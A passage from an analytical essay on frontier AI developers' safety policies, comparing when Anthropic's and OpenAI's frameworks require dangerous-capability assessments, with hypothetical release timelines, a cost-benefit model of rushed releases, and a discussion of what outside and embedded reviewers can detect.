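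So the premise holds for triggers that rest on judgement but mostly fails for those based on dates or raw compute. A policy gives the developer more control as its triggers move from dates and numbers to judgement, as Anthropic's have since 2023.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see some gaps in assessment. They noticed at once that GPT-4.1 had no system card, and they can run their own tests on any model sold to the public. But a missing system card doesn't show that the developer skipped the tests. Outside testers may also learn little about what a model could do without its safeguards, because the public version usually refuses dangerous requests. They can't test models that are only available inside the company.

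The most serious challenge to the third premise came on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its work from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover on-site access, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has begun similar work with embedded evaluators.

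Assessors who work in the building and talk to staff could easily hear about a model that nobody has assessed. But OpenAI describes their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so they may not look into whether a model should have had a capability assessment unless somebody asks them to. The company could help by giving them a list of every model in use, with the date of its last assessment or the reason it didn't need one.

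Anthropic has reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see its full Risk Reports. Until July 2026, it had to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a fair reason, and 200 people is still a lot, but they too read only about the models that the report covers.

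### One product history under four policies

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. A developer finishes a full assessment of model A at month 0. At month 2 it releases model B, with 1.8 times A's effective compute, and at month 4 it releases model C, with 3.2 times A's. At month 5 it releases a small coding model distilled from C, and at month 7 it gives C new agent tools. At month 8 its staff start using an internal model with five times A's effective compute.

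The table shows how OpenAI's 2025 framework and three versions of Anthropic's policy apply to the same events. It assumes that no test gives an alarming result, that B and C count as frontier models, and that the company published a Risk Report at month 0. "Judgement" means that the company has an obligation only if it reaches a certain view of the model or the change.

| Month | Event | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
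|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B goes on sale | May skip | May skip | Must run automated tests | Judgement |
| 3 | Three months have passed | Must assess | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 4 | C goes on sale | May skip | May skip | Must run automated tests | Judgement |
| 5 | The coding model goes on sale | May wait until month 6 | May skip | Judgement | May wait for a Risk Report |
| 6 | Six months have passed | Must assess | Must assess in full | Nothing due | Must publish a Risk Report with evaluations |
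| 7 | C gets new agent tools | May wait until month 9 | May wait until month 12 | Judgement | May wait for a Risk Report |
| 8 | Staff start using the internal model | May wait until month 9 | May wait until month 12 | Judgement | Judgement |

The 2023 policy called for the most rounds, at months 3, 6 and 9, and its three-month rounds were explicitly meant to pick up improvements in tools. But a round could be small, because Anthropic allowed staff to test in stages, starting with a simple multiple-choice test and continuing only if the model did well. The policy also did not name a baseline model, so someone who measured from A would say the internal model was due for testing as soon as its training passed 4x.

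OpenAI's framework is the only one of the four that clearly requires tests before B and C go on sale. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, B could be on sale for four months before a full assessment of any model was due. But OpenAI's required tests are automated, and everything after month 4 depends on judgement.

Under the 2026 policy, the company must decide whether B and C are each "significantly more capable" than every model it has publicly analysed. If the system card for B analysed B's risks, the company can compare C with B, a step of 1.8x instead of 3.2x. The Risk Report at month 6 must cover B and C in any case. The report could miss the coding model by a day, because its coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication.

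Now suppose that every judgement goes the convenient way:

| Policy | Least testing by the end of month 8 | When the internal model must be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Two rounds, possibly with only the first stage of tests | Month 9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | One full assessment | Month 12 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated tests of B and C | Only if the company releases it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Evaluations for one Risk Report | Only if the company releases it or uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research |

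The model in the last column is the company's most capable. Under the convenient reading of both current texts, staff could use it indefinitely without anyone having to test it for dangerous capabilities. A sensible company would probably reject that reading for a model so far ahead of its others, but it would be free to accept it.

### What the assessment at month 6 changes

Under the 2025 policy, the natural choice at month 6 is to assess C, the strongest model so far. C then becomes the baseline model, and the internal model's lead shrinks from 5x to:

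5 / 3.2 ≈ 1.6

This is far below the 4x threshold. The next full assessment is due at month 12, or earlier if a model reaches 12.8 times A's effective compute (4 × 3.2). If C had not been assessed, the internal model would have been due for an assessment because it has 5 times A's effective compute.

This reset is mostly justified. If the company has good evidence that C is well short of a dangerous level, a model 1.6 times beyond C is less worrying than one five times beyond anything it has tested. The assessment of C also had to include a forecast of how further training and better techniques would change the results by the next round. But if the testers assessed C poorly, the company has lowered its estimate of the internal model's lead without learning much about the danger.

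Oddly, a company could also owe one fewer assessment because it finished another one quickly. The internal model's effective compute passes 4x at some point during its pretraining. If this happens while testers are still working on C, the baseline is still A and the internal model needs its own full assessment. If it happens a week after they finish, the baseline is C and the internal model doesn't need one.

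Or suppose that the company voluntarily assesses B in full at month 2. The next full assessment is then due six months later, at month 8 instead of month 6, so C is on sale for four months without one rather than two. But the internal model arrives just as that assessment falls due, so it could be tested four months earlier than it otherwise would be. An extra assessment can therefore make the public less safe and the company's own staff safer, or the reverse, depending on the release calendar, which the company knows in advance and outsiders don't.

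### The case for flexibility

Rules about testing go out of date quickly. Anthropic gave this as its reason in 2024 when it stopped using tests that its board had approved in advance. It said that a fixed test might miss a new danger or signal danger far too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up. OpenAI had a similar problem with its whole framework, which it was rewriting only sixteen months after the last revision.

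A rigid rule can also take up time that people could use better. Anthropic's three-month rounds left its testers too little time to build better tests. Karnofsky argues more generally that the people who carry out a safety policy are often those who care most about safety, so a badly chosen rule diverts them from more important work. If they think the rule is unreasonable, they may also start to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

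His example comes from security. The old policy led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into a few measures against theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. He still thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. A testing rule could cause the same problem if it made staff repeat a biology test every quarter while models were becoming dangerous in other ways.

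Developers have also done more than the minimum under flexible policies. Anthropic ran tests on Claude Opus 4.1 that its policy didn't require, and OpenAI followed up its early warning about Astra. But the companies chose to publicise these cases, and a company that tests voluntarily can stop whenever it likes.

Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that writing honestly about risk will probably be easier now that a bad finding has less drastic consequences. Under the old policy, some findings would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause, perhaps for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

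This seems right, but it supports a different change from the one Anthropic made. If the problem is what happens after a bad result, the company can soften the consequences and keep a strict schedule for the tests. A strict schedule is easier to accept once a bad result no longer means an automatic pause. Karnofsky's argument is a good defence of dropping the commitment to pause, but it offers little support for dropping the fixed triggers for full assessments.

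### When a release is urgent

Critics of flexible triggers reply that a company is most likely to use its freedom when it is in a hurry. This doesn't require bad faith. Suppose that a company assesses a model whenever the expected benefit is greater than the cost of the delay. If D is the cost of the delay, H is the harm that an assessment would prevent if the model were dangerous, and p is the chance that it is dangerous, the company runs the assessment when:

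p > D / H

Suppose H is $1 billion and a month's delay normally costs $5 million. The company assesses any model with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Then a rival launches a competing product, and a month's delay costs $50 million. The company now assesses only models with more than a 5% chance. A model with a 2% chance would get a full assessment before the rival's launch but not after it, although it is equally dangerous.

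A company that weighed the harm to everybody might still defend that decision. But the company itself bears the loss from a delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so it is likely to set H too low. This incentive can influence people even if they never do the calculation explicitly. A team that badly wants to release a model will find it easier to believe that the model is an incremental update.

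A fixed trigger makes the assessment due even if the delay is expensive. Staff might still rush it, so a fixed trigger works best with a minimum testing time, like the 20 business days the EU's Code gives as an example.

Karnofsky's answer is that a company with little interest in safety will probably abandon a commitment as soon as it seriously hurts its business, which would also damage the reputation of such policies. He doesn't think any frontier company would pause for long because of such a commitment. If he is right, a fixed trigger restrains only companies that already care about safety, which need it least.

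He may well be right about pauses, but a missed test is different. A company that wants to skip an assessment under a fixed rule has to break the rule or change it. Anthropic promises to publish any change to its policy by the day it takes effect, and California requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. Under a flexible rule, the company can skip the same assessment and publish nothing. Fixed triggers can't stop a company from testing less, but they make people much more likely to find out.

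Karnofsky himself provides the best evidence that firm commitments can work. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons if the old policy hadn't set a clear goal. Reaching that goal took researchers, product teams, people dealing with customers and outside partners, many of whom had other priorities. He concludes that a commitment works best when it is ambitious, achievable and very likely to be beneficial.

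A testing schedule can meet that standard more easily than a promise to pause. Anthropic admitted to overrunning its three-month interval only once, by three days. Testing every three months turned out to be too frequent to be clearly beneficial, but that is a reason to choose a better interval, which the company did in 2024.

Flexibility is much easier to justify over how to test than over whether to test the company's strongest model at all. Testers need freedom to replace a test that has become too easy, follow up an odd result, and use new techniques. A low fixed minimum, such as automated tests before wide use and a full assessment every six months, would preserve most of the useful flexibility.

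The companies seem to see some of this themselves. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would cover every frontier reinforcement learning run, so staff wouldn't have to decide first whether a run looks dangerous. Williams and Freund suggest other firm rules that would burden Anthropic little, such as requiring the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level.

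### What independent reviews can show

Karnofsky accepts that the freedom to do the right thing is also "flexibility to do nothing". He relies on outsiders to compare companies' published reports and put pressure on those whose reports are weak. How well this works depends on what the outsiders can examine.

METR's comparison of safety policies shows what the published texts have in common, including rules on when to test. But it can't show whether a company ran the tests, and if every company's rule were equally weak, none would stand out as weak.

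An outside standard helps with that problem. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, evaluated Anthropic's original policy against the UK government's October 2023 guidance, so the policy could fall short even if no other company had a better one. But it covered only one company and, again, only the text of its policy. Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's new policy with its old one and concluded that without broader outside review the company would be "grading its own homework". They mostly accepted the company's reasons for the change, though comparing documents can't confirm or refute those reasons.

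Another weakness of ratings that score companies on their published policies is that a company could gain points by describing a testing schedule in detail and lose none for applying it narrowly. A company that tested everything but wrote little about it would score badly.

Comparing dates can help a study of compliance show more of what developers did. Anyone could work out how long after each major model's release its model card appeared, which was 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this delay is only a rough guide to late testing. METR had unpublished data when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it was checking the company's conclusion on automated research, not looking for models that had missed an assessment.

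None of these methods reveals much about motive. For example, either better tools or commercial pressure could explain OpenAI's shorter testing periods.

Some invented numbers show how weak a single case is. Suppose that one company in five cuts corners and always skips the full assessment of an update. The other four are careful, but they also skip it 80% of the time, because most updates really are minor. After seeing a company skip one, the chance that it cuts corners is:

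0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%

The skipped assessment raises the chance that the company cuts corners only from 20% to 24%. Repeated skipping can be much more informative. Suppose that before an urgent release, corner-cutters skip the assessment 90% of the time and careful companies skip it 50% of the time. If a company skips it before five urgent releases in a row, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it cuts corners rises from 20% to about 83%.

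Testimony from insiders is more direct but needs careful reading. Karnofsky was in a position to know about the pressure at Anthropic to reach a conclusion, and his account of it is unusually frank. But the account was part of his case for changing the policy, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure, and it doesn't show that anyone gave in.

To find a pattern like the one in the example, a reviewer would need to know which models a company considered assessing, what it decided and when, and how urgently it wanted each release. Companies don't publish this information. Embedded assessors could collect it if the companies let them, and even one year of it would probably reveal more than another comparison of policies.
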